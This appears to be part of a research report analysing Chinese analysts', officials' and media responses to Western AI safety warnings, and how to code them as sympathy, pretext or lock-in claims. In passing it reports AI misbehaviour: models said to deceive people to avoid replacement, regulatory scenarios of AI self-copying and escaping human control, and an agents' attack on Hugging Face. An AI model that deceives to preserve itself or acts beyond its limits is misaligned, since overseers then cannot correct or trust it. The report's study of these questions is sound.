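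In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report that The Straits Times also carried, Lily Kuo contrasts Silicon Valley's fear of an unstoppable AI with a possible response in Beijing, which is to pull the plug, shut down the internet and detain whoever was responsible. According to a caption to the report, many people in China find warnings of AI doom "remote and distinctly Western". The Straits Times' AI-generated summary adds the very broad claim that Chinese culture sees AI as part of nature.

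Someone who finds these warnings remote may be indifferent, or may expect AI to bring great benefits and believe the government can control it. Neither attitude involves a belief about why Americans give the warnings. The answers in the table are invented.

| Attitude | "Could AI escape human control?" | "Why do American companies warn about it?" |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | "I've never thought about it." | "No idea." |
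| Optimism | "No, someone would switch it off." | "They've seen too many films." |
| Containment reading | "Maybe, maybe not." | "To keep China behind." |

Only the second question identifies the containment reading. A survey of whether AI worries or excites people can't identify it, however large the sample. It could also misclassify someone like Liu, who says he is optimistic about what AI will be able to do and pessimistic about whether people will still be able to concentrate on one thing.

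Both optimists about AI and people frightened of it may suspect American motives, but someone who has never thought about the warnings can't have a view of their purpose. If indifference is as widespread as Kuo's report suggests, the containment reading is probably less common among the general public than among people who follow AI closely. A pollster could easily miss this, because many people who have never heard of Anthropic might still say that American companies use AI safety to hold China back, based on what they know about chip bans.

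## Analysts at CICIR, CASS, CIIS and Tsinghua

Foreign policy analysts in China read American companies' warnings about AI as part of their job, while many other people there may never have thought about why the companies issue them. Published work by named analysts gives little support to the common assumption that the state's security think tanks are hostile to Western AI safety and Tsinghua's scholars are open to it. Analysts at CICIR and CASS have warned about loss of control much as Tsinghua's scholars have, and what analysts write seems to depend more on the event or claim they are responding to than on where they work.

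### Four views from one week in May

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to start official talks on AI. A week later Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation with an office in Beijing, summarised the reaction in China in an English digest, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). The digest presents four views published between 11 and 14 May, two of them from Tsinghua's CISS.

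On 12 May Xiao Qian argued that talk of an "AI race" deepens mistrust and creates the wrong incentives for safety. She thought a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and proposed narrow steps, such as technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a way to notify each other of incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted Britain, France and Russia to join the existing agreement that humans must control nuclear weapons. He considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wanted Beijing and Washington to work out red lines that both could accept. He also listed loss of control over AI agents among the risks the two countries should assess together.

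Cai Cuihong, deputy director of a centre for AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, favoured exchanging incident reports and evaluation methods, but said that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. She also warned against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as security matters.

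This comes close to a lock-in claim, but Cai was describing what China would refuse, and she didn't say that any current proposal would fix an American lead in place. Her Fudan colleague Xin Qiang similarly told Global Times in September that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing advantages (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Analysts can use this wording to hint at an accusation without making it. Coders should label such remarks separately as conditional warnings, because otherwise the number of lock-in claims will depend on how each coder reads the hint.

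The fourth view came from CICIR, the think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, and expressed at least as much concern about AI as the two from Tsinghua. In an essay of 13 May, CICIR analysts warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead an effective response. They cited the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence. They would be unlikely to rely on Western safety research if they believed it was a cover for containment.

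The essay is less informative because of its date. It appeared on the day the visit began, and in it the analysts called for "constructive strategic stability" between the two countries. According to a Fudan University account of the summit, the meeting then promoted "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The wording is so similar that the CICIR analysts were probably following the diplomatic line. They may well believe what they wrote about AI, but they might have written something less friendly if there had been no summit that week.

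### Critics of Washington who fear loss of control

Better evidence is an interview Li Yan gave some months before the summit, when there was less need to be polite. Li directs CICIR's institute for technology and cyber security. According to the summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, from late 2025, she named two global dangers. One was that people could lose control of advanced, self-learning AI. The other was that uncertainty about technology could lead great powers to misjudge each other and drift into a confrontation they couldn't stop.

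Li also accused the United States of building cognitive warfare (attempts to shape how people think) into its military planning since 2015. She said that Washington views China's rise as a "tech war", and compared this to how it once contained the Soviet Union and Japan. Someone searching for "containment" would find this passage and might count it as a containment reading.

Li's interview should be coded as sympathetic engagement with the risk, with a note of her hostility to American policy. She described an American strategy of deregulating at home and working with a small group of allies while shutting others out. She objected to Americans dropping rules to stay ahead, not to their safety warnings.

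Fu Ying of Tsinghua, the former vice foreign minister, took a very similar position in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025). She divides Chinese concern about AI safety into levels. The first is the harm that AI applications already cause, and the second is the technology's future risks and the international cooperation they require. She adds "geopolitical interference" as a third, and blames "consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress" for poisoning the atmosphere.

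Fu sees containment itself as a threat to AI safety, which is almost the reverse of the claim that AI safety is a pretext for containment. She recalls telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries turned advanced AI against each other, the machines would be more likely to "gain the upper hand". She also disagrees with Bengio about open-source models. He worried that criminals could misuse them, while she thinks openness helps people find flaws sooner and finds the secrecy of some large companies more worrying. This is an ordinary disagreement about how to make AI safe, though someone classifying her views could mistake it for suspicion of Western safety research.

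The two CASS scholars are milder. Concordia AI reported that Zhao Hai, who directs a programme on international politics there, called for the government dialogue on AI to resume at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. By itself that shows little, since a Chinese scholar at Davos is talking mainly to foreigners and has good reason to sound constructive.

Zhou Hui of the CASS Institute of Law called for a comprehensive AI law in a long academic journal essay, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarised in late 2025. He rejected the idea that China could develop first and regulate later, and cited scientists' warnings that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could threaten human survival. He therefore wanted a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions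 to prevent abuse.

Zhou is unlikely to have thought that Westerners invented this danger to hold China back, since he asked Beijing for a power to halt Chinese models. He also had a competitive motive, arguing that regulating AI would give China more say over global rules. That motive explains why he wanted a law, but not why he wanted the law to include that power.

Other state researchers are less worried about the same danger but show no suspicion of where the concern comes from. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, published a report on AI safety in November 2025. According to Concordia AI, the report ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority. The academy's researchers judged the harm to be very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring.

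### Whom Concordia AI selects

The CICIR essay, Li's interview, Zhao's appeal and Zhou's article contain no pretext or lock-in claim about AI safety. But four items can't show that such claims are rare at institutes as large as CICIR and CASS, especially since all four come from Concordia AI, whose purpose was to report on AI safety in China. A proper search would start with the institutes' own journals and websites, and include analysts who write about the United States or trade and never attend AI safety meetings.

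The May digest covers the period around Trump's visit but gives no rule for choosing experts. Concordia AI's regular newsletter puts its experts under the heading "Expert views on AI Risks", which acts as a selection rule. Zhou easily qualifies, but an analyst who thinks the whole subject is American propaganda is less likely to write an article that an editor would put under that heading.

Concordia reports hostile remarks, and its summary of Li's interview lists her accusations against the United States. But the takeaways at the top of the newsletter mention only the two dangers she described, so someone who read only those would get a more sympathetic impression of Li than someone who read the whole newsletter.

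Concordia also publishes a longer survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, and its newsletter archive dates the 2026 edition to 14 July. That was two weeks before the American employees' statement on pacing and two months before Amodei's essay, so the survey can't be used to measure the reaction to either. Concordia explained in an earlier slide deck that it selected technical research by starting with a dataset of papers and preprints relevant to the safety of the most advanced models. Experts are harder to select systematically, because nobody has a comparable list of every interview and opinion piece by a Chinese analyst. Any share of sympathetic experts calculated from Concordia's digests would describe the people Concordia chose to summarise.

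### Xie Hui and the "China AI threat"

Xie Hui, an assistant research fellow at CIIS, the think tank under the Foreign Ministry, made the clearest containment argument from any of these institutions. Xie's *“中国AI威胁论”：借安全之名行排他之实* (2026), roughly "The 'China AI threat theory': exclusion in the name of security", appeared on 30 September. It was published in Chinese on China.com.cn, a state news portal that described Xie as a special commentator, so the main audience was domestic.

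The title reads like a pretext claim about AI safety, but the article is mostly about something else.

| Part of the article | Xie's argument | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Amodei says a Chinese advantage in AI could endanger American security, and Reuters says China is preparing humanoid robots for war | China as a threat |
| First argument | A robot that can run, box and carry loads is a long way from a working weapon | Military threat claims |
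| Second argument | Americans call their own military AI innovation and China's a threat | Military threat claims |
| Third argument | Talk of security justifies restrictions on China, and the wish for restrictions makes such talk seem more necessary | National security and technology controls |
| Fourth argument | Overstretching security makes everyone less secure, while China has kept updating its own AI safety rules | Partly AI safety |
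| Close | Exclusion in the name of security will split the world's AI industry and damage the safety that all countries want | AI safety and technology controls |

Xie's 19-paragraph article gives Amodei one sentence. It doesn't mention Amodei's call for a slowdown or the possibility of AI escaping human control. Xie mainly criticizes the Reuters report and makes some fair points, for example that Reuters itself found no evidence of armed humanoid robots in active Chinese units and that the US Army is exploring similar machines.

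Xie's third argument is the important one for measuring prevalence. Xie says that fear of China and restrictions on China reinforce each other, until national security turns from a principle for managing risk into a tool for shutting out a competitor. Xie is accusing Americans of using security as a pretext, but means America's security from China rather than from AI. Xie treats the dangers of AI as real and says that its military use deserves serious attention. Xie's final complaint, that exclusion will harm AI safety, is close to Fu's position.

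Xie's article therefore belongs with the claims that national security is a pretext, not with the claims that AI safety is a means of containment. It is a borderline case, like Hu's column about the cage, because one could reasonably object that Xie begins with Amodei, whose remark about China came in an essay on safety, and that Chinese readers will connect the two. Even if the article counts, one commentary by a junior researcher can't establish the view of CIIS as a whole.

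### Institution, audience or occasion

The May digest helps separate these explanations because everyone in it was writing on the same occasion. Analysts from CICIR and Tsinghua wrote very similar things. If institution were the main influence, they should have differed visibly that week, although diplomatic caution may have narrowed the gap.

The institutions also differ less than they seem to. CISS at Tsinghua accepts research commissions from the foreign, science and finance ministries, according to the centre's description of its AI work. Its scholars can be suspicious of Western rules, as Zhu and Su were in their 2023 report on military AI.

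On 25 May, an account of the Trump–Xi summit by Fudan's centre for AI governance described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising. But on 17 June five of the centre's researchers published a much more suspicious article, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), first on WeChat and then in English. It responded to an Anthropic report of 4 June, which warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors and called for leading laboratories to slow down or pause together.

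The Fudan researchers focused on Anthropic's commercial motives. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, a week after investors valued it at $965 billion, and published the call three days later. The researchers argued that a reputation for safety helps justify such a valuation, and that when Anthropic publishes figures meant to show that the risk is close, it also advertises how capable its models are. They pointed out that Amodei had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. They also relayed the view that a pause would keep new companies out and prolong Anthropic's advantage. This passage is a commercial-motive claim because it concerns one company's lead over its competitors, though a coder looking for lock-in could easily miscount it.

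They also doubted the plan for reasons unrelated to motive. A pause would be hard to verify because a laboratory can train a model secretly in a private data centre. The technology would also pass through several generations while governments negotiated.

The researchers discuss China only towards the end. They warn that corporate calls for a pause could become tools of geopolitical competition. They add that Anthropic's two limits on military use, which forbid mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, mainly protect the American public. They also cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations.

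The May and June articles are compatible, since someone can want governments to talk and still doubt a company that is about to sell shares.

In Foreign Policy on 31 August, Xiao Qian called the growing agreement on safety encouraging and asked both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before their talks. She also criticised Beijing for not stating a clear agenda. Two weeks later she told Global Times that Amodei wanted restrictions on Chinese companies to protect his own. Her employer was the same, and both texts were in English and mainly for foreigners, so these factors can't explain the change. But the subject had changed from intergovernmental talks to an American executive who wanted to deny China chips, and a Global Times reporter decided which of her comments to print.

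Occasion here means what an analyst was asked about, more than the state of relations that week. Xie's article was hostile because it responded to a report about Chinese war robots, even though it came out six days after a summit at which the two governments agreed to keep talking about AI.

Audience explains less than one might expect, since texts written for domestic readers differed in tone. Zhou discussed human extinction in a specialist journal. In a July interview with People's Daily, which the newsletter Pekingnology relayed to English readers, Xue Lan of Tsinghua discussed AI's risks and China's responsibility for governing it. Xie's article was the most hostile of all. Each of these comparisons depends on only one or two texts, which is enough to cast doubt on the usual assumption about institutions but not to rank the three influences with confidence.

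| Analyst | Institution | Date | Outlet and likely audience | Main code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu | Tsinghua | February 2025 | English article, foreign readers | Sympathetic engagement |
| Li Yan | CICIR | Late 2025 | Interview, audience unclear | Sympathetic engagement |
| Zhou Hui | CASS | Late 2025 | Academic journal, specialists | Sympathetic engagement |
| Zhao Hai | CASS | January 2026 | Davos, foreign listeners | Sympathetic engagement |
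| Sun Chenghao | Tsinghua | May 2026 | Summit commentary, audience unclear | Sympathetic engagement |
| Unnamed analysts | CICIR | May 2026 | Summit essay, audience unclear | Sympathetic engagement |
| Cai Cuihong | Fudan | May 2026 | Summit commentary, audience unclear | Sympathetic engagement, with a conditional lock-in warning |
| Five researchers | Fudan | June 2026 | WeChat, domestic readers | Commercial-motive claim |
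| Xue Lan | Tsinghua | July 2026 | People's Daily, domestic readers | Sympathetic engagement |
| Xiao Qian | Tsinghua | August 2026 | Foreign Policy, foreign readers | Sympathetic engagement, with an objection to sanctions |
| Xiao Qian | Tsinghua | September 2026 | Global Times, foreign readers | Objection to attached measures |
| Xie Hui | CIIS | September 2026 | China.com.cn, domestic readers | Pretext claim about national security |

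### The same analysts in Chinese and English

Some foreign readers suspect that Chinese scholars are conciliatory in English and say what they really think in Chinese. Readers can check this by comparing the Chinese and English versions of five essays that CISS published in June 2026. The English edition is *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues.

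In both versions of her essay, Xiao asks Washington to stop viewing every question of AI governance in terms of "technological containment". The Chinese version uses the term *jishu ezhi* (技术遏制), so a keyword search would find it. But she is complaining about how Americans approach China, and she calls AI safety one of the few areas where cooperation is still possible.

In English, Xiao writes of "a growing risk" that geopolitical confrontation will absorb AI governance entirely, while the Chinese version describes this as already happening. This one small difference in tone makes the Chinese gloomier, but it doesn't add an accusation. Sun's essay has no comparable difference. In both languages he hopes that the two countries can come to see each other as sharing a risk, and he lists loss of control among their common problems.

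The Foreign Policy article is a harder test because it criticises Beijing. CISS posted a Chinese translation three days later, marked as for reference only. The translation keeps the criticism but slightly softens the consequence, saying that the United States has shaped the discussion "to a certain extent". The headline changed more, from one that refers to "mutual distrust" to one that says the two countries should pursue practical cooperation as well as compete.

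A coder could also misread the other Chinese essays in the June collection. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes that the United States uses export controls to preserve a generational lead in technology, and hopes to turn that lead into global standards. This resembles a lock-in claim, but it concerns American industrial policy, not safety rules. Lu also uses the Chinese word for "lock-in" (锁定), to warn that the United States could get stuck on a single technical approach. Qi Haotian of Peking University writes that China's principles for military AI don't fundamentally conflict with America's "responsible AI".

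These essays are a favourable sample. They draw on 14 rounds of unofficial talks that CISS has held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019, and people who join such talks usually think they are worthwhile. Analysts who know that both versions will appear on the same website also have a strong reason to keep them consistent.

A tougher comparison would use Chinese texts that nobody planned to publish in English, such as Cai's Chinese journal article on AI and great-power rivalry. She describes "symbiotic competition" between China and the United States, and argues that shared risks, entangled supply chains and cooperation among technical specialists restrain conflict between them. This argument is no more hostile than what she said during the summit.

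Cai also gave an interview to Guancha, which her centre posted in English as *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Its introduction refers to a campaign to "hem in" China's high-technology industries that began under the first Trump administration. That phrase is not Cai's and describes measures such as the blacklisting of Huawei, so it does not show that she has hardened her view since May.

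## What the party's theory journal and the security minister say

Analysts at state think tanks may know what officials believe, but they can't commit the government to anything. Official texts are better evidence of whether senior officials support the containment view, although some are far more authoritative than others. China specialists usually rank these texts by how far each commits the leadership, roughly as follows.

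| Authority | Kind of text | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Top leaders' speeches and documents of the party centre | Xi's speech in Shanghai, July 2026 |
| High | Ministry statements, and essays that ministers sign with their titles | Chen Yixin's essay, September 2026 |
| Middle | Articles under pen names in party publications | The Qiushi essay, November 2026 |
| Lower | Scholars' articles and interviews in party publications | A People's Daily interview with Zeng Yi, January 2026 |
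| Lowest | Tabloid commentary | Global Times on the "Cold War script" |

This is a rule of thumb, and specialists can reasonably disagree about the middle rows. Its best support is that writers lower down copy from those higher up. In July, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on Qiushi's website, that AI must always remain under human control and that countries should oppose stretching the concept of national security. The November Qiushi essay makes both statements in the same words, and both closely follow Xi's speech in Shanghai, so the two articles aren't independent evidence.

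Pen names also indicate rank. *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda*, by Tsai and Kao, lists over 20 writing teams through which party bodies publish their views. Outsiders may take the byline for a journalist's name, but party insiders can tell which body it represents. For example, Tsai explains in *中共內部的政治暗碼* (roughly, "Political codes inside the Chinese Communist Party") that "Zhong Zuwen" sounds like an abbreviation of "writing team of the Central Organisation Department". He thinks party bodies use such names because party norms of unity discourage them from openly promoting their own interests or criticising other officials.

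The ranking shows who is committed to a text's position, but not how many people agree with it or how frankly its author wrote. Senior officials tend to be vaguer than tabloid writers and often refer to "certain countries" when they plainly mean the United States. A minister's essay that lacks a blunt accusation is therefore weaker evidence that its author doesn't hold the view than a newspaper column that lacks one.

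### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, which is a likely place to find suspicion of American motives if it is common anywhere in the government. On 13 September 2026 he published an essay in China Cyberspace, a magazine run by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and wants China to speed up work on a system for controlling AI's risks.

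The six risks appear in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (roughly, "China's state security minister: AI development brings six major risks"; 2026), a report on the financial site JRJ.

| Risk | Chen's examples | Source of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes and automated accounts spreading rumours | "Hostile forces" |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which speed up the search for software flaws | Countries and organisations with such models |
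| Espionage and leaks | AI-assisted data collection, and Chinese users giving sensitive data to foreign AI products | Foreign intelligence agencies and careless users |
| Technological monopoly | Blacklists, technology controls, control of industry standards and closed-source models | "Relevant countries" |
| Social order | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility for automated decisions | The technology, and laws that lag behind it |
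| Warfare | AI-assisted intelligence in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Armed forces |

Chen is mostly worried about what people will do with AI, and he uses *anquan* mainly to mean security against enemies. Thorbecke noted in The Straits Times (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, 2026) that Chen doesn't mention human extinction and that his first concern is social stability. Chen's essay therefore doesn't show that Chinese intelligence shares Anthropic's fears.

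Chen comes closest to a containment reading in the fourth risk. He writes that the countries concerned use their lead to restrict other countries' access to advanced technology in the name of "safeguarding national security", a phrase he puts in quotation marks. Like Xie Hui, he treats national security as the pretext, not warnings that AI is dangerous. His reference to industry standards resembles a lock-in claim, though he doesn't say that these are safety standards. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* (Sizov, 2026), the passage echoes Xi's objection in July to stretching the concept of national security.

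Chen takes the reputation of the American model Mythos at face value. He treats the model as a sign that cyberattacks have entered a new stage, rather than dismissing its reputation as marketing or intimidation. As security minister, he has an institutional interest in believing in threats. Still, his list of the ways foreigners use AI against China was an obvious place to say that they exaggerate AI's dangers to hold China back, and he didn't say so.

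Chen's essay came out one day after Amodei's. Ministers rarely write long magazine essays in a day, so he almost certainly wrote it before Amodei's was published, and his silence about a slowdown is probably not a response to it. Sizov reports no sign that anyone coordinated the timing. But Chen did have time to consider the calls for a slowdown that Americans made in June and July. His silence about those is slight evidence that he didn't consider them an important part of American pressure on China.

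### The Qiushi essay

Two months later, on 16 November, the party's theory journal printed a much more explicit warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

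The Chinese term is *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发). In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that some Chinese readers read it more loosely as "intelligence burst", which could mean rapid progress without AI improving itself. The context favours the stronger translation, "intelligence explosion", because Qing Yuan had written a little earlier that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution.

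The first part of the essay describes the challenges, including the threat to survival. The criticism of American conduct comes in the second part, on the weaknesses of existing governance. There, Qing Yuan accuses "certain countries" of treating AI too broadly as a security matter, repeatedly imposing export controls, bypassing the United Nations and forcing a single set of values on others. Qing Yuan writes that these practices widen the gap between rich and poor countries and make it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment.

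Qing Yuan blames these countries for obstructing work on the danger, but never says they invented or exaggerated it. The two subjects come closest in the third part, where a sentence on keeping AI under human control is followed by the one against stretching the concept of national security. But these are the lines that follow Xi, and placing them together doesn't make one the motive for the other.

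Qing Yuan's essay contains more that a coder could read as a lock-in claim. The author writes that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital, and that poorer countries end up adapting to rules they had little part in writing. Qing Yuan also opposes imposing one regulatory model on everyone. But the argument is that a lead in technology gives countries power over the rules, whereas a lock-in claim is that safety rules would preserve the lead. Qing Yuan also describes the developing world in general, not China, as disadvantaged. The opposition to a single regulatory model fits "objection to attached measures" better, and the essay as a whole is sympathetic to concern about the risk.

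### Who is Qing Yuan?

According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. That seems right, but the essay's authority depends on who wrote it. WordDisk's encyclopedia entry *Qiushi* cites the journal's estimate that leaders and senior officials write about 60% of its articles. Other contributors include scholars and researchers.

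In April 2026 Chen, a serving minister, wrote in Qiushi about military AI as a front in the rivalry between great powers (MLex, *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry*, 2026). His article commits him to the views in it. The November essay carries only the name Qing Yuan (青原), with no post or institution, so it doesn't commit any identifiable official.

Qing Yuan is probably a pseudonym. In 2010 People's Daily ran a series of important editorials under the assumed name Zheng Qingyuan (郑青原), which ends in the same two characters, according to China Media Project's *Who is Zheng Qingyuan* (2010). The resemblance is suggestive, but the bylines appeared sixteen years apart in different publications, and there is no direct evidence that the same people were behind them. If Qing Yuan is a pen name for Qiushi's editors or for a party body, the essay carries more weight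 than a scholar's opinion. It still isn't a statement by the leadership, and jacquesthibs notes that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Qiushi's editors evidently stood by the warning, because on 27 November the journal's website published two digests of the essay under a column name. The first, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), repeats the passage on human survival word for word. The second, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), covers the remedies. Neither includes the part that criticises export controls, so a coder who found only the digests would record much less hostility to the United States than the full essay contains.

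The essay's timing is another reason for some caution. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after it appeared, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. An article calling for cooperation against a shared danger suited that meeting. But Qing Yuan could have argued for cooperation without raising human survival. The essay recommends safety testing, emergency plans and firm red lines, along with room for industry to experiment, and doesn't use the danger to argue for a slowdown.

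### Loss of control in the state's own guidance

China's regulators were using similar language well before the summit. Standards and cybersecurity bodies guided by the Cyberspace Administration published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the framework raised the possibility that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

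Version 2.0, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. According to a later expert commentary on the regulator's website, this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Qing Yuan's warning was therefore new mainly because of where it appeared.

Under version 2.0, humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should have "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). Companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0.

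Sheehan and Singer think the main audience for both versions was domestic, although the official English translations mean all this could be for show. The Cyberspace Administration released version 2.0 during China's Cybersecurity Week rather than waiting for the United Nations General Assembly a week later, and officials had already begun turning version 1.0 into technical standards for Chinese developers. In May 2026 Chinese regulators also named "operational loss of control" as a risk in joint guidelines for AI agents.

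Officials who believed that loss of control was an American story designed to slow China down would have little reason to plan for it in guidance for Chinese companies. But the framework isn't binding, so adopting the language committed them to little. Sheehan and Singer add that it covers nearly thirty risks, and that China's binding AI rules have mostly been about politically sensitive content. The framework is good evidence that regulators accept that loss of control is possible, but not of what they think about Anthropic's motives, which a technical document would be unlikely to discuss.

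### Accepting the danger and suspecting the messenger

Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that China had warned of AI's dangers "even as" it dismissed American calls to slow down. The two positions are consistent, despite the tension that "even as" suggests, because a Chinese official can fear advanced AI and still think that Americans use the fear against China.

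In the China Daily article *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Tsinghua researcher Dong Ting argues that defining AI risk has itself become an international competition, in which countries and companies promote the dangers that suit their interests. This gives a reason to expect the combination, since someone who holds this view would look for a motive behind any warning, including a true one.

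Researchers therefore can't infer one belief from the other. If they treated acceptance of the risk as proof of trust, they would misclassify the Global Times commentary of 13 September, which expresses concern about AI but also claims that safety is a pretext. They would make the opposite mistake with Zhong Yan's commentary if they equated criticism of America with the containment view. Zhong blames the United States for that summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and says that American policy pays too little attention to safety, but wants Americans to take the danger more seriously. Zhong even explains the danger with the Western philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclips.

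People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, has also given sympathetic coverage to a Western statement calling for a halt to work on superintelligence. In the January 2026 interview *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (roughly, "Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), a commentator for the paper asked Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, why so many prominent people had signed the statement in October 2025. Zeng answered that current models already deceive people to avoid being replaced, and that the central danger is losing control of a system whose goals differ from human values. He spoke for himself, so the interview doesn't commit the party to a halt, but the editors evidently saw no need to present the statement as a plot against China.

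## What English readers are shown

People who read only English can't check what Zeng told People's Daily, or read most of the other Chinese texts on this subject. They depend on someone to find and choose a text, cut it, translate it and give it a headline, and on other writers to cite the English version. Each step can make the containment view look more or less common than it is, even when everyone involved is accurate.

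| Step | How it can raise the apparent share | How it can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Reporters watch state outlets that publish fast and in English | Safety researchers follow scientists who already talk about safety |
| Choice | A quarrel makes better news than agreement | A compiler wants evidence that China would cooperate |
| Excerpting | The accusation stays and the concession goes | The warning about AI stays and the complaint about America goes |
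| Translation | A complaint about national security comes out as one about safety | An official translator softens an accusation |
| Headline | An objection to chip controls becomes an objection to a slowdown | The title mentions only the speaker's fear of AI |
| Citation | Many sites repeat one newspaper's view | Many memos quote the same few scientists |

### MIRI's promising signals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that wants an international agreement to halt the race towards superintelligence. In April 2026 it published a three-page memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, which it updated in July. MIRI says the memo is meant to collect statements in which Chinese officials and well-known experts express a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI".

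| Type of speaker | April entries | July entries | Original language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders, diplomats and ministries | 5 | 6 | Chinese |
| Scholars | 3 | 4 | Mostly English |
| CnAISDA, the AI safety network | 1 | 1 | Mixed |
| Bletchley Declaration, signed by China and others | 1 | 1 | English |
| The Economist | 1 | 0 | English |
| Total | 11 | 12 | |

The July edition added Xi's Shanghai speech and a panel that Zeng Yi and Xue Lan held with the American senator Bernie Sanders. It dropped a passage from The Economist, which said that a 2024 party meeting had called for monitoring "AI safety" and explained the term as AI's potential to endanger humans. That was a journalist's interpretation of *anquan*, so the list is probably better without it.

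The memo's title limits it to promising material, which excludes pretext claims, lock-in claims and complaints about chip controls. Their absence is therefore no evidence of how rare they are. The memo is much better evidence against any claim in Washington that Chinese leaders never talk about losing control of AI, because one speech by Xi is enough to refute it.

MIRI's excerpts also leave out criticism of the United States by the people it quotes. One is from a 2023 speech to the United Nations Security Council in which Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador, said he wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* reports that in the same speech Zhang accused a "certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and maliciously obstructing other countries' technology. MIRI also quotes Xi on loss of control but omits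 his line in the same speech about overstretching national security.

Neither missing passage presents Western AI safety as a means of containment, because neither speaker was complaining about safety warnings. But someone who reads only the memo won't learn that officials who worry about AI also resent American policy, and may be surprised to see that resentment in the news.

Zeng Yi appears in four of the list's 12 entries. Only two of the six official entries, Xi's and Zhang's, mention AI escaping human control. The other four concern nuclear weapons or call for global rules in general terms. Nearly all of the 18 footnotes link to English-language pages, so the memo mostly gathers statements that had already reached English readers. One footnote links to Global Times, which had published Zeng's warning to the Security Council about human extinction.

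### The news in September

English news reports on Amodei's essay give the opposite impression. The Reuters report in The Straits Times has only one Chinese source, the Global Times commentary. Castillo and Chan draw on that commentary and on the Foreign and Commerce Ministries, and mention the state security minister's call for work on AI risks in a single sentence. Neither report quotes a Chinese scientist, engineer or executive. Stan cites three Chinese researchers, but Global Times had interviewed all of them.

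The reporters had little time to do better. Global Times put its English article online at 00:06 on Monday 14 September, when few other Chinese outlets had anything to offer a foreign correspondent. The column in which Hu Xijin accepts that Amodei wants to reduce the danger, and mentions Chinese technologists who agree with him, appeared in Chinese at 17:06 that day, more than four hours after the Reuters story and less than an hour before the Associated Press report. A newspaper that comments first, in English and in colourful language, tends to be overrepresented in next-day coverage.

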